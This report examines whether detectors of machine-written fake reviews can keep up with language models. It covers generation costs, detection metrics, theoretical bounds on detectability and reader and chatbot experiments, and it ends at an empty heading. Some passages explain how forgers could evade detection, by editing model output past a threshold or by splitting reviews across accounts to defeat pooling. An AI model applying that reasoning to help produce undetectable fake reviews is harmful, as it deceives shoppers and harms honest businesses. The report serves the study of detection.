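# Whether Detection of Machine-Written Fake Reviews Can Keep Pace with Generation

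## Fake reviews, machine-written reviews and what keeping pace means

A fake review is one that does not reflect a real experience of the product or service and that someone posts to mislead, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Fake reviews appear wherever customers rate things, including online shops, hotels, restaurants, medical practices and piano teachers. In 2023 the UK Department for Business and Trade estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake, and that most of these were positive, according to *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone can have a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text) write a fake review in seconds.

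Review platforms such as Amazon, Yelp and Trustpilot try to find and remove fake reviews. They look at the wording and at other evidence, such as who posted the review, when, and whether that person bought anything. Whether they keep up as language models improve depends a good deal on how one defines "fake" and "keeping up".

### Who fakes reviews, and why

*Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (Yao, Viswanath and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research on Yelp which found that an extra star could raise a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9%. For a restaurant with sales of $1 million a year, that is $50,000 to $90,000.

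A business can use fake reviews to praise itself or to damage a rival. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) suggests that attacking a rival may be safer, because it widens the gap in ratings without drawing a platform's attention to the business that gains. Brokers often arrange the reviews. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers who recruit reviewers through Facebook with free products or commissions, and specialised websites that coordinate individuals or bots.

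Some people post fake reviews to build up their own accounts, and these reviews need not help or harm the businesses they describe. Max Spero, who runs the detection company Pangram Labs, told ABC News that many AI-generated reviews on Yelp seemed to come from people trying to earn the site's "Elite" badge (*The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, 2024). Kay Dean, a former federal investigator who runs the watchdog group Fake Review Watch, says fraudsters want the badge because it makes a profile look more realistic.

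### From paid writers to language models

Before language models could write fake reviews, people wrote them. In what researchers call "crowdturfing," a business pays a crowd of workers small sums to post the reviews it wants. Yao and colleagues cited earlier work that put the price of a Yelp review at $1 to $10, and found an average of $19.60 in their own sample of 20 posts on a marketing forum. They thought crowdturfing was limited by the cost of each review and because hired workers tended to post in bursts, which detection systems could pick up.

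Their own experiment showed that a neural network could write fake reviews in place of people. They used a recurrent network, an early kind of language model, to produce five-star restaurant reviews, and then ran 600 surveys in which people read 20 reviews of one restaurant, up to five of them machine-written. At the generator's most convincing setting, readers marked only 16% of the machine-written reviews as fake, and most of the reviews they marked were real. Machine-written reviews were more often recognizable by their repetition than by bad spelling. In another round, readers rated the machine-written reviews they had mistaken for real ones 3.15 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.28 for the real ones.

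Yao and colleagues also proposed a way to detect machine-written reviews by their pattern of individual characters. The pattern differs from that of real reviews because a small network loses some of the statistical detail of the reviews it learns from. A forger could reduce the loss with a bigger network, but the computing power needed would rise steeply while the benefit shrank. This argument was reasonable in 2017, when the forger had to train and run the network, but it looks much weaker now that a forger can rent a far larger one by the word.

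Two years later *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) presented automatic generation as a cheaper and more efficient successor to paid crowds. According to Meng and colleagues' summary, Salminen and co-authors found in 2022 that people struggled to recognise machine-written reviews, while a model trained for the task did well. ChatGPT appeared that November, and The Transparency Company, which uses software to look for fake reviews, told ABC News that it began to see AI-generated ones in large numbers in mid-2023. By 2025 the readers whom Meng and colleagues tested were right 50.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

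### What the text costs

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens equal roughly 75 English words. The 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews that Lerman and colleagues collected average 33 words, or about 45 tokens, each. In July 2024, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) announcement priced the output of a small, cheap model at 60 cents per million tokens. At that price, the output for a million reviews costs about $27. A 100-token prompt for each review adds $15, at 15 cents per million input tokens. A million human-written reviews, at $1 to $10 each, would have cost between $1 million and $10 million.

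Prices have fallen since. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest GPT-6 model on OpenAI's 2026 price list, costs 50 cents per million output tokens, so the same million reviews would cost $22.50. That understates the change, because the buyer also gets a better model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls about five- to tenfold a year. Models that reason before they answer use extra tokens that the customer pays for and never sees, but even 500 of these per review would add only $250 to the cost of a million reviews at Luna's price.

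The comparison with human writers is not quite fair, however, because the $19.60 on the forum presumably bought a posted review, from an account that could post it. Amazon's *Community Guidelines* require a customer to have spent $50 on the site in the past 12 months before writing a review. Suppose that a forger opened new accounts and posted ten reviews from each. A million reviews would then take 100,000 accounts and $5 million of purchases, compared with $27 for the text. The forger would keep the goods, and could avoid much of the expense by recruiting people who already shop there, so the $5 million is only an illustration. It suggests that language models have removed the cost of writing and left most of the other costs unchanged.

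### Two questions about one review

Whether a language model wrote a review and whether the review is fake are separate questions, and people often run them together. All four combinations occur:

| | A person wrote the text | A language model wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine** | A diner describes last night's meal in her own words | A real customer, unsure of his English, tells a chatbot what went wrong with his kettle and posts its draft |
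| **Fake** | A paid worker describes a terrible evening at a restaurant he has never visited | A seller has a model produce 200 five-star reviews of a lamp that nobody has used |

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces the rules on fake reviews. The CMA's *Fake reviews guidance* defines a review as fake if it claims to be based on a person's genuine experience but is not, regardless of whether it is positive or negative and whether a person or a machine wrote it. A text classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to decide from the words alone whether a text is machine-written. Even a perfect one would miss every fake review written by a person, and it would flag machine-written reviews that are based on genuine experience.

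Platforms differ on whether customers may use AI to help write reviews. Amazon and Trustpilot told ABC News in 2024 that they would accept such reviews as long as they reflected a genuine experience. Yelp said its guidelines require reviewers to write their own copy. Correctly identifying a review as machine-written is therefore evidence of a broken rule on Yelp, but on Amazon it is only a reason to check whether the experience was genuine.

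### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each review a score, and the platform picks a threshold above which it acts. Researchers describe the result with a handful of measures:

- The catch rate, or true positive rate, is the share of machine-written or fake reviews that the detector flags.
- The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of genuine or human-written reviews that it wrongly flags.
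- The base rate is the share of all submitted reviews that really are of the kind the platform is looking for.
- Precision is the share of flagged reviews that the detector flagged correctly.
- The F1 score combines precision and catch rate in one number from 0 to 1: twice their product, divided by their sum.
- AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random machine-written text above a random human-written one. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

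Precision equals *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false alarm rate.

A hypothetical platform receives 1,000,000 reviews, of which 50,000 (5%) are machine-written fakes. Its detector catches 90% of the fakes and has a false alarm rate of 1% on the other 950,000 reviews. Then a new language model comes out, the forgers switch to it, and the catch rate falls to 27% while the false alarm rate stays the same.

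| | Catch rate 90% | Catch rate 27% |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 45,000 | 13,500 |
| Fakes missed | 5,000 | 36,500 |
| Other reviews wrongly flagged | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Precision | about 83% | about 59% |
| F1 score | 0.86 | 0.37 |

Precision drops because the detector still wrongly flags 9,500 honest reviews but correctly flags far fewer fakes. The total number of flags falls from 54,500 to 23,000, and a platform with no independent way of finding fakes could easily mistake this for a decline in fake reviews.

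In the example, every machine-written review is fake. If another 50,000 of the million reviews come from real customers who drafted with AI, a text classifier that catches 90% of machine-written text will flag 45,000 of those too, along with 1% of the remaining 900,000. About 91% of the 99,000 flagged reviews will still be machine-written, but only 45,000 will be machine-written fakes, so more than half of the flags will be wrong if the classifier is used to find fakes.

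Base rates matter just as much when reading a published test. If half the texts in the test set are machine-written, the detector with the 90% catch rate and 1% false alarm rate has a precision of 99%. On a site where one review in 200 is a machine-written fake, its precision is 31%. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the proportion of fakes in their data at Yelp's own level, about 12%. They trained a conventional classifier on reviews that Yelp had filtered out and tested it on their machine-written ones. It caught 58% of the most difficult batch, with a precision of 18%. At that proportion of fakes, it must have flagged about a third of the genuine reviews.

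AUROC has a different weakness because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no platform could use. If the scores of human and machine texts follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means catching only 50% of machine texts at a 1% false alarm rate, and an AUROC of 0.8 means catching about 13%.

### Four tests of keeping pace

A claim that detection is keeping pace could mean any of four things, and a detector could do well on one and badly on another.

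The simplest meaning of keeping pace is that the catch rate, at a fixed false alarm rate, holds steady from one model release to the next. The false alarm rate has to stay fixed because a platform can always catch more fakes by lowering its threshold and flagging more honest customers. A stable catch rate reported without the false alarm rate is therefore weak evidence that detection is keeping pace.

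A fall in the catch rate does less harm if it is short. The makers of a detector can collect text from the new model and retrain, so it is useful to measure the recovery time separately and compare it with the time between releases. Lerman and colleagues, who used OpenAI's price cuts and releases to look for shifts in Trustpilot ratings, list five new text-generating models between November 2023 and December 2024, or about one every three months from a single company. If each release had cut the catch rate from 90% to 27% and recovery had taken seven weeks, the detector would have spent about half its time at the lower rate. Its average catch rate would have been roughly 60%, although a test run after a recovery and before the next release would still have measured 90%.

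To detect fake reviews, the platform pays for computing, engineers and investigators, and it loses some honest reviews to false alarms. The forger pays for text, accounts, purchases and perhaps a broker, and in the United States also risks a fine under a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024. The forger should care about the price of each review that survives. Suppose that each attempt uses up $5 worth of account. At a catch rate of 90%, only one attempt in ten gets through, so a surviving review costs $50; at 27%, it costs about $7. If text were the only expense, a surviving review would cost a small fraction of a cent in either case, and the detector would hardly deter anyone. The protection that a given catch rate provides therefore depends heavily on what else the platform makes a forger pay for.

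The last test is how many fakes readers still see. That number depends on how many fakes forgers submit, what share the detector catches, and how long each fake stays up. If submissions rise tenfold and the catch rate stays at 90%, readers see ten times as many fakes, even though the detector is no worse. Removal counts do not show how many fakes remain. Trustpilot's figure of about 6% of reviews removed a year would fit a site with almost no fakes left or one with a great many. The number of fakes readers see is probably the test that matters most to shoppers, but it is also the hardest to carry out, because someone has to count the fakes that the platform's own detector missed.

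## What theory says about telling machine text from human text

Retraining a detector on a new model's reviews helps only while those reviews still differ from human ones. If a model wrote every possible review exactly as often as people do, no detector could tell the two apart. Two papers from 2023 formalized this limit. One concluded that detection will get harder as models improve, and the other that it remains possible given enough text. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that these results do not contradict each other. They rest on different assumptions, and the practical question is which of these hold on a review site.

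### Total variation distance

Both results use total variation distance (TV), which measures how far apart two sources of text are. A human-written review and a machine-written one may have different chances of falling in a given set of reviews, such as all those that contain the word "amazing". TV is the largest such difference across all possible sets. It is 0 if the two sources are equally likely to produce any given review, and 1 if no review could come from both.

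Suppose, for illustration, that every review is blunt, balanced or gushing:

| | Blunt | Balanced | Gushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Machine reviews | 30% | 30% | 40% |

No set of reviews gives a larger gap than the gushing ones, which make up 40% of machine-written reviews and 20% of human-written ones, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2. The two distributions overlap by 80%, the sum of the smaller figure in each column. A detector that flags every gushing review has a catch rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 20%. If half of all reviews are machine-written, the lowest error rate any detector can reach is ½(1 − TV), which is 40% here, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

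Real reviews differ in far more than three ways, and nobody can list the probability of every possible text. Researchers can therefore only estimate TV for real writing, or show that it lies above or below some value.

### A ceiling on any detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

At any given threshold, a detector flags some set of reviews, so by the definition of TV its catch rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most TV. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots catch rate against false alarm rate, in a square with sides of length 1. The highest curve possible under this limit starts at a catch rate of TV, climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and then stays flat. The area above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area under it is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2,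 which expands to the formula above.

With a TV of 0.2, the formula limits AUROC to at most 0.68. Even the best detector may fall short of this limit. In the three-way example, the best possible AUROC is 0.63.

The same rule limits a platform more severely at the thresholds it would use in practice. With a TV of 0.2 and a false alarm rate of 1%, the catch rate cannot exceed 21%, so the hypothetical site would catch at most 10,500 of its 50,000 machine-written fakes. Sadasivan and colleagues calculate that catching 90% at the same false alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.89, which means the two sources would have to be almost entirely separate.

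### Pooling many reviews

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to examine, such as the many posts of a Twitter account suspected of being a bot. A difference between human and machine text that is too small to identify the source of one post can be enough across a few hundred, just as a slightly biased coin is much easier to spot after a thousand tosses than after one.

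Let δ be the TV for a single review, and suppose that *n* reviews all come from one source, each independent of the others.

1. By the definition of TV, there is a set of reviews that a machine hits more often than a person, or less often, by exactly δ. Take the case where the human chance is *p* and the machine chance is *p* + δ.
2. Count how many of the *n* reviews fall in the set. A human source gives *pn* on average and a machine (*p* + δ)*n*. Call the source a machine if the count is above the halfway point, (*p* + δ/2)*n*.
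3. A mistake now requires the observed share to stray from its average by at least δ/2. A standard inequality for independent trials, the Chernoff bound, limits the chance of this to exp(−*n*δ²/2). Since there are two kinds of mistake, the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at most 2·exp(−*n*δ²/2).

With a total variation distance of 0.2 and 200 reviews, the two error rates sum to at most 2·exp(−200·0.04/2), or about 3.7%. In the three-way example, a human source would produce 40 gushing reviews on average and a machine would produce 80, so the detector would set its threshold at 60.

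| TV for one review | Highest AUROC on one review | Highest catch rate at 1% false alarms | Reviews enough to bring the two error rates to 3.7% in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% | 32 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 200 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 11% | 800 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 6% | 3,200 |

Each time TV halves, the number of reviews quadruples. These numbers are enough to tell apart any two sources with the given TV, but some pairs need far fewer. For example, if one machine-written review in five contained a phrase that no person ever writes, and the rest matched human writing perfectly, TV would again be 0.2. Yet the chance that at least one of 20 machine-written reviews would contain the phrase is about 99%.

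Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea on news articles and encyclopaedia paragraphs. When they gave a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. This supports the argument, but the gain is larger than expected. If the scores for human and machine text follow bell curves of equal width, a second passage should raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something besides combining passages probably contributed.

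### Are models converging on human writing?

The ceiling holds for any TV, but the prediction that detection will get harder also assumes that more advanced models have a smaller TV from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues state this assumption openly. Their main evidence on real text comes from GPT-2, a 2019 model, for which estimated TV fell as the model got larger. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of words. This grouping discards most of the information a detector could use, and the experiment compares sizes of one early model, not successive generations. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further, arguing that the goal of training is to converge on human text and that detection can therefore only be temporary.

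That is a fair description of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text that people wrote. Companies then train their models to follow instructions, which seems to make the models' writing less like human writing. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with versions by older models without instruction training and newer models with it. The journalists' grammar and vocabulary were about as varied in 2025 as in 2023, while the newer models were less varied than the older ones in both respects. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, 2025) compared four ChatGPT models with 240 human writers and found that the newer models' use of vocabulary was less human-like. Neither study measured TV, and the first does not separate the effect of a model's age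 from the effect of how it was trained. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with steady convergence.

Working detectors provide more direct evidence, because TV must be at least as large as a detector's catch rate minus its false alarm rate. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, trained detectors on scientific abstracts rewritten by 23 model versions, the latest from August 2026. When detectors were tested on the same version they were trained on, the median catch rate was 99.9% at a false alarm rate of 1%. This implies a TV of about 0.989 or more for the typical version, so TV has not vanished, at least for abstracts.

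Poor detection does not prove that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is low. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, notes that an accuracy of *a* on a balanced test implies a TV of at least 2*a* − 1, but a poor score may only mean that the detector is poor. On a balanced test, the 50.8% accuracy of Meng and colleagues' readers would show only that TV is at least 0.016, so TV could still have almost any value.

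A high TV also guarantees only that a good detector could exist. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf, 2025) applies a standard bound on a trained classifier's error when the text it classifies changes. The bound grows with the distance between the old generator's text and the new one's. A detector can therefore fail on a new model whose writing is still far from human, and retraining should then help.

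The closest evidence on product reviews comes from *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026), in which six recent models wrote Amazon reviews in the style of particular customers. Most of the models' reviews formed clusters apart from the human ones. A classifier choosing among seven sources (the six models and people) correctly identified more than 95% of the human reviews but fewer than 74% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. It most often mislabelled the rest of Gemini's reviews as human. Gemini had copied many phrases from the customers' own reviews, which explains some of the resemblance.

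However, the prompts for these reviews asked for 600 to 900 words, while the average Trustpilot review has 33. Shortening a text can never help the best possible detector and may hurt it, so TV could be close to 1 for long reviews and much lower for short ones. If the ceiling matters anywhere, it is probably for a single review of two or three sentences, which none of these experiments measured.

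Editing can also reduce the distance between machine and human text. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) derives the threshold at which editing can make detection impossible. For example, if a model never gives any text more than twice the probability that some human source gives it, replacing half of the model's output in the right way could reproduce that source exactly, and no test could tell the two apart. Detection remains possible when less of the text is edited than the threshold.

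### Many kinds of human writer

Both 2023 papers treat human writing as one known distribution. Garland drops this assumption for university essays, where the examiner does not know how a given student normally writes. If a share π of writers are within a TV of δ of the machine, any detector with catch rate *c* must have an average false alarm rate of at least π(*c* − δ). In Garland's illustration, 10% of writers are within a TV of 0.05 of the machine. A detector that catches 80% of machine text must then flag at least 75% of these writers' text, which makes its average false alarm rate across all writers at least 7.5%.

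On the hypothetical review site, a false alarm rate of 7.5% would mean wrongly flagging about 71,000 reviews to catch 40,000 fakes. If a platform promised every customer a false alarm rate of no more than 1%, and its most machine-like customer's writing had a total variation distance of 0.05 from machine text, its catch rate could not exceed 6%.

The 10% is an illustration, and Garland says that nobody has measured it. Nakajima and Mizuno's results imply that the share is about 1% or less for scientific abstracts, since their detectors could not have done so well otherwise. The share could be much larger for reviews, because many customers write some version of "great product, fast delivery", but this is a guess.

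### Independence, and knowing which reviews belong together

Differences among human writers also make pooling less reliable. The calculation with 200 reviews assumes that a human source draws each review from the overall human mix, but real customers have habits. A customer who writes 30% blunt, 30% balanced and 40% gushing reviews exactly matches the machine in the three-way example. More reviews would measure her habits more precisely, but even 2,000 would not distinguish her from the machine.

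Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, designed a test for monitoring a source over time. They show that false alarms accumulate if a platform flags an account as soon as any one of its texts trips a detector. With a false alarm rate of 1% per review, this method would wrongly flag 87% of honest customers who had written 200 reviews. Their test keeps a running balance that starts at 1 and tends to grow when the account's detector scores differ from those of a pool of human texts. To limit the overall false alarm rate to 1%, it flags the account as machine-written when the balance reaches 100, and this limit holds however long the platform watches. But the limit applies only to people whose average score equals the pool's. The test would eventually flag a human customer whose average differed.

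Machine-written reviews may not be independent either. A forger who asks for ten reviews of the same lamp at once may get ten variations on one review. In the worst case, these carry little more information than a single review, so it could take 2,000 reviews to provide 200 independent observations. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent texts, and the number of texts required rises with the size of each related batch and the strength of the dependence. However, ten reviews that resemble one another more than honest reviews do are themselves suspicious, and the counting argument does not use this clue.

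The larger difficulty is knowing which reviews to pool. A forger who needs 200 reviews can post ten from each of 20 accounts. For ten reviews and a TV of 0.2, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out. In the three-way example, a platform that flagged every account with at least three gushing reviews out of ten would wrongly flag 32% of honest accounts and miss 17% of the machine ones. To pool all 200 reviews, the platform has to know that the 20 accounts belong together. The reviews' wording does not show this directly, and platforms look for it mainly in account behaviour.

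Mistakes in grouping increase the number of reviews needed for detection. If half the reviews in a pool come from honest customers, the pool's effective TV falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the number needed rises from 200 to 800. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) derives the same reduction for machine text that contains human-like passages, and *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) extends the analysis to sentences that depend on one another.

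Even without grouping reviews, a platform can estimate how many are machine-written. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) treats a collection as a mixture of human and machine text and estimates the machine share without classifying individual documents. In the three-way example, 20% of reviews would be gushing on a site with no machine-written reviews, and 21% on a site where 5% were machine-written. Among a million reviews, chance would be very unlikely to produce that difference. The platform would know that it had about 50,000 machine-written reviews, but not which ones they were. It would also need an accurate human baseline, because a rise in gushing human reviews from 20% to 21% would produce the same figure.

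### Evidence outside the text

Both theorems, as applied in their papers, compare human text with machine text, not genuine reviews with fake ones. If a forger and an honest customer give the same model similar instructions, the total variation distance between their reviews could be close to 0 even when both are far from human writing. In that case, no improvement in text detection would help tell the fake reviews from the genuine ones.

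The ceiling applies to whatever the detector observes, so a platform can raise it by observing more. Schnell describes this as changing the experiment. A watermark makes machine text differ more from human text, and a record of how someone produced a text gives the detector something else to examine. For reviews, the detector can also examine accounts, purchases and devices. Suppose that 90% of genuine reviewers had a matching purchase on record and only 10% of forgers did. The total variation distance between fake and genuine reviews would then be at least 0.8, even if the wording were identical. Neither theorem covers how long such a gap would last.

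## Experiments on whether people and chatbots can spot machine-written reviews

The theoretical limits apply to the best possible detector. Shoppers and moderators who judge a review by impression may do much worse. In several experiments, readers scored at or near chance. Chatbots did no better on reviews in early 2025, but by late 2026 the best models recognised longer machine-written texts almost every time.

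### Readers

Meng and colleagues drew 25 reviews at random from Amazon's home and kitchen category and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more in a similar style. They recruited 300 UK adults, chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and kept 288 for the analysis. Each reader acted as an Amazon quality-assurance worker, saw all 50 reviews in random order with product details, and marked each "real" or "fake".

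The readers flagged 35.8% of the machine-written reviews and 34.2% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Their confidence still averaged 67 out of 100, and neither confidence nor time spent was significantly linked to accuracy. Accuracy rose gradually during the session and levelled off at about 51.5%. Younger readers did slightly better, but familiarity with language models made no difference.

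The average might have hidden some readers with real talent, but probably few. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, close to the 7 or so that pure guessing on 50 reviews would produce.

Readers also did poorly when they were offered money for accuracy. Kovács (2024), in *The Turing test of online reviews*, used 100 Yelp reviews from 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and 100 that GPT-4 wrote about the same restaurants. Readers classified about half correctly, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *AI gives itself five stars*. The Association of American Universities' 2024 article *AI Can Write a More Believable Restaurant Review Than a Human Can* adds that readers could earn a bonus by classifying 16 of 20 reviews correctly, and that 6 of the 151 did. If everyone had guessed, about one reader would have earned the bonus, so a few may have had some skill.

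In a further experiment, Kovács asked another 150 people to rate reviews on a five-point scale from "most likely human" to "most likely AI". They judged 64% of the machine-written reviews to be human, but only 53% of the human ones. Readers evidently picked up some information from the wording but drew the wrong conclusion from it. If they had reversed every answer, they would have been right about 55% of the time.

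Two smaller experiments on restaurant reviews had similar results. *Genuine or Fake?* (Fröhnel, Santelmann and Zarnekow, 2025) collected 906 judgements from 151 consumers, who were right 53.2% of the time. The margin of error is about 3 points, so this is at the edge of what guessing could produce. *Convincingness of AI-Generated Restaurant Reviews* (Tuomi, Zainal Abidin and colleagues, 2025) collected 800 judgements and also found accuracy close to chance. People who said they knew online reviews well were more confident but no more accurate.

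In *Combat AI With AI* (2023), readers could not effectively distinguish genuine restaurant reviews from those written by GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Reader accuracy therefore had little room left to fall with newer models, which makes it a poor measure of whether detection is keeping pace.

Results for other kinds of text are similar, with some exceptions. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, which gave 24 estimates of how accurately people judge text. Only two were clearly above 50%. That count is somewhat too low, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of readers and ignored how many texts each one judged. Two admissions raters who identified machine-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy therefore did not count as clearly better than chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) also cites research in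 which people who used language models daily for writing were good at recognising machine-written non-fiction. Some people can apparently do this well when they have a longer text and relevant experience, but it is doubtful that they could do it with a 33-word review.

### Distrust of praise

People tend to assume that a review is real, but less so when it is positive. *The Illusion of Authenticity in Online Reviews* found broad support for both tendencies in five experiments. It argues that readers trust positive reviews less because they easily imagine why someone would fake praise, and suspect the reviewer more or less automatically.

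People also tend to trust negative reviews more than positive ones when the reviews are written by humans. GPB, a public broadcaster in the US state of Georgia, described an experiment in which 400 people each read eight hotel reviews, half of them fakes that people had written. They generally trusted the negative reviews more. Tuomi and colleagues found the same preference whether a person or a machine had written the review, and Fröhnel and colleagues found that consumers were especially bad at detecting negative machine-written reviews.

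In the experiment by Meng and colleagues, the higher the star rating, the more accurately readers identified machine-written reviews (a correlation of 0.75) and the less accurately they identified human ones (−0.72). Readers were more suspicious of praise, whether a person or a machine had written it. ABC News reported researchers' advice to treat overly enthusiastic or negative reviews as red flags. Readers already do this with praise, and as a result they wrongly flag some honest positive reviews.

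A fake one-star review of a rival draws much less suspicion. This gap is worrying because Lerman and colleagues found that unverified Trustpilot reviews became more negative relative to verified ones just after new model releases.

### Chatbots as judges in 2025

Meng and colleagues also gave the 50 reviews to seven leading language models, three times each in separate sessions. The models received the same text and product details as the readers, but no pictures.

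| Judge | Machine-written reviews flagged (catch rate) | Human reviews flagged (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 288 readers | 36% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 9% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 8% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7% | 20% |
| o1 | 1% | 0% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 0% |

None of the models was right more than half the time, though their average stated confidence was 86 out of 100. Most leaned heavily towards calling reviews real, and Grok-3 called every review real. The o1 model had written the 25 machine reviews, but it flagged them only once in 75 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, but it flagged human reviews about twice as often as machine-written ones.

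Meng and colleagues call this tendency a "veracity bias" and suggest it comes from training data written mostly by people. A judge that labels nearly all text as human-written will often be right outside the laboratory. On the hypothetical site where 5% of reviews are machine-written fakes, Grok-3's policy would be 95% accurate but catch none of the fakes.

Length may also have contributed to the models' errors. They tended to label longer reviews as real, whoever wrote them, and o1's reviews averaged 66 words, compared with 36 for human reviews. A few very long reviews account for much of that difference, so length is probably only part of the explanation.

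These results are weak evidence of how well trained classifiers perform, because the models answered one standard question and had no labelled examples to learn from. *A grounded theory of how consumers determine the veracity* (Walther, Watson and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a program trained for the task detected fake reviews with 81% accuracy, compared with 57% for human judges.

### Newer chatbots

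The 2025 results for chatbots are now out of date, at least for longer texts. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026 the same plain prompt and one document at a time, with no tools or examples. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy at telling who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

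The improvement did not come from flagging more human writing. In a larger set, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. False alarms were more common on recent news, where the models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram's commercial detector had labelled human. Some of those flagged articles may have been machine-written. If all were errors and the rates carried over to the hypothetical site, a model would wrongly flag between 4,750 and 47,500 of its other 950,000 reviews.

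GPT-4o scored close to chance in both experiments. This suggests that the chatbots' failure on reviews in 2025 was due in large part to the limits of the models at the time, and that current models would do better. It is unclear how much better, because the documents in the 2026 test averaged 751 words and so offered far more evidence than a 33-word review. They also came from essays, news, fiction, academic writing and other sources, but apparently not from product reviews.

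Desai and colleagues also asked the models who had come up with a text's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to people 99% of the time when people had supplied the ideas and a model the prose, and to a model 89% of the time when a model had supplied both. This could in principle help a platform distinguish honest customers who draft their own ideas with a chatbot from forgers, who may leave the ideas to the model. But a short review contains few ideas, and a forger could supply those too.

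Cost is a smaller obstacle. Desai and colleagues paid about $27 per 1,000 documents to use GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, roughly what it cost to generate the text of a million short reviews with GPT-4o mini at its 2024 price. Shorter inputs would reduce the cost, though the model would still have to write out its reasoning. A large platform could afford this, especially if it checked only reviews that already seemed suspicious.

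The newest model used to write reviews in the experiments with readers is o1, from 2024. The natural next step is to repeat the review experiments with 2026 models as both writers and judges. This would require new reviews, because Meng and colleagues published theirs in 2025 and newer models may have trained on them.

### How far the laboratory results carry

The main weakness of the experiment by Meng and colleagues is that it used only 50 reviews. With 288 readers, the 50.8% is a precise estimate for those reviews, but only 25 of them were machine-written, all by one model with one set of instructions. If the share of readers who judged a review correctly had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across reviews, the margin of error for reviews in general would be about 5.5 points either way, however many readers took part. The agreement between experiments on kitchen goods and on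 restaurants is better evidence than the number of readers in any one experiment.

The "real" reviews were taken from Amazon and Yelp, and some may have been fakes written by people. The experiments therefore tested whether readers could tell that a machine had written a review, not whether they could tell that a review was dishonest.

Some differences between the experiments and a real site would make machine-written reviews easier to spot, and others would make them harder to spot. Participants knew that some of the reviews were machine-written, but shoppers get no such warning. Ramos describes a small study of conversations in which people identified their partner correctly 85% of the time if they knew beforehand that it might be a chatbot, and 52% of the time if they did not. So shoppers may well do worse than participants did in the laboratory.

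Shoppers, however, see more than the text. Walther and colleagues interviewed 25 online shoppers in Germany and the Netherlands and concluded that people first scan a review for relevance and only then consider whether to trust it. Earlier research they summarise found that people also look at the reviewer's name, the seller's reputation and the site where the review appears. The experiments removed most of this evidence. They show that readers can tell very little from the words alone, but not how well a careful shopper could spot machine-written reviews with the whole page and the reviewer's profile.

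### Readers' reports and moderators' impressions

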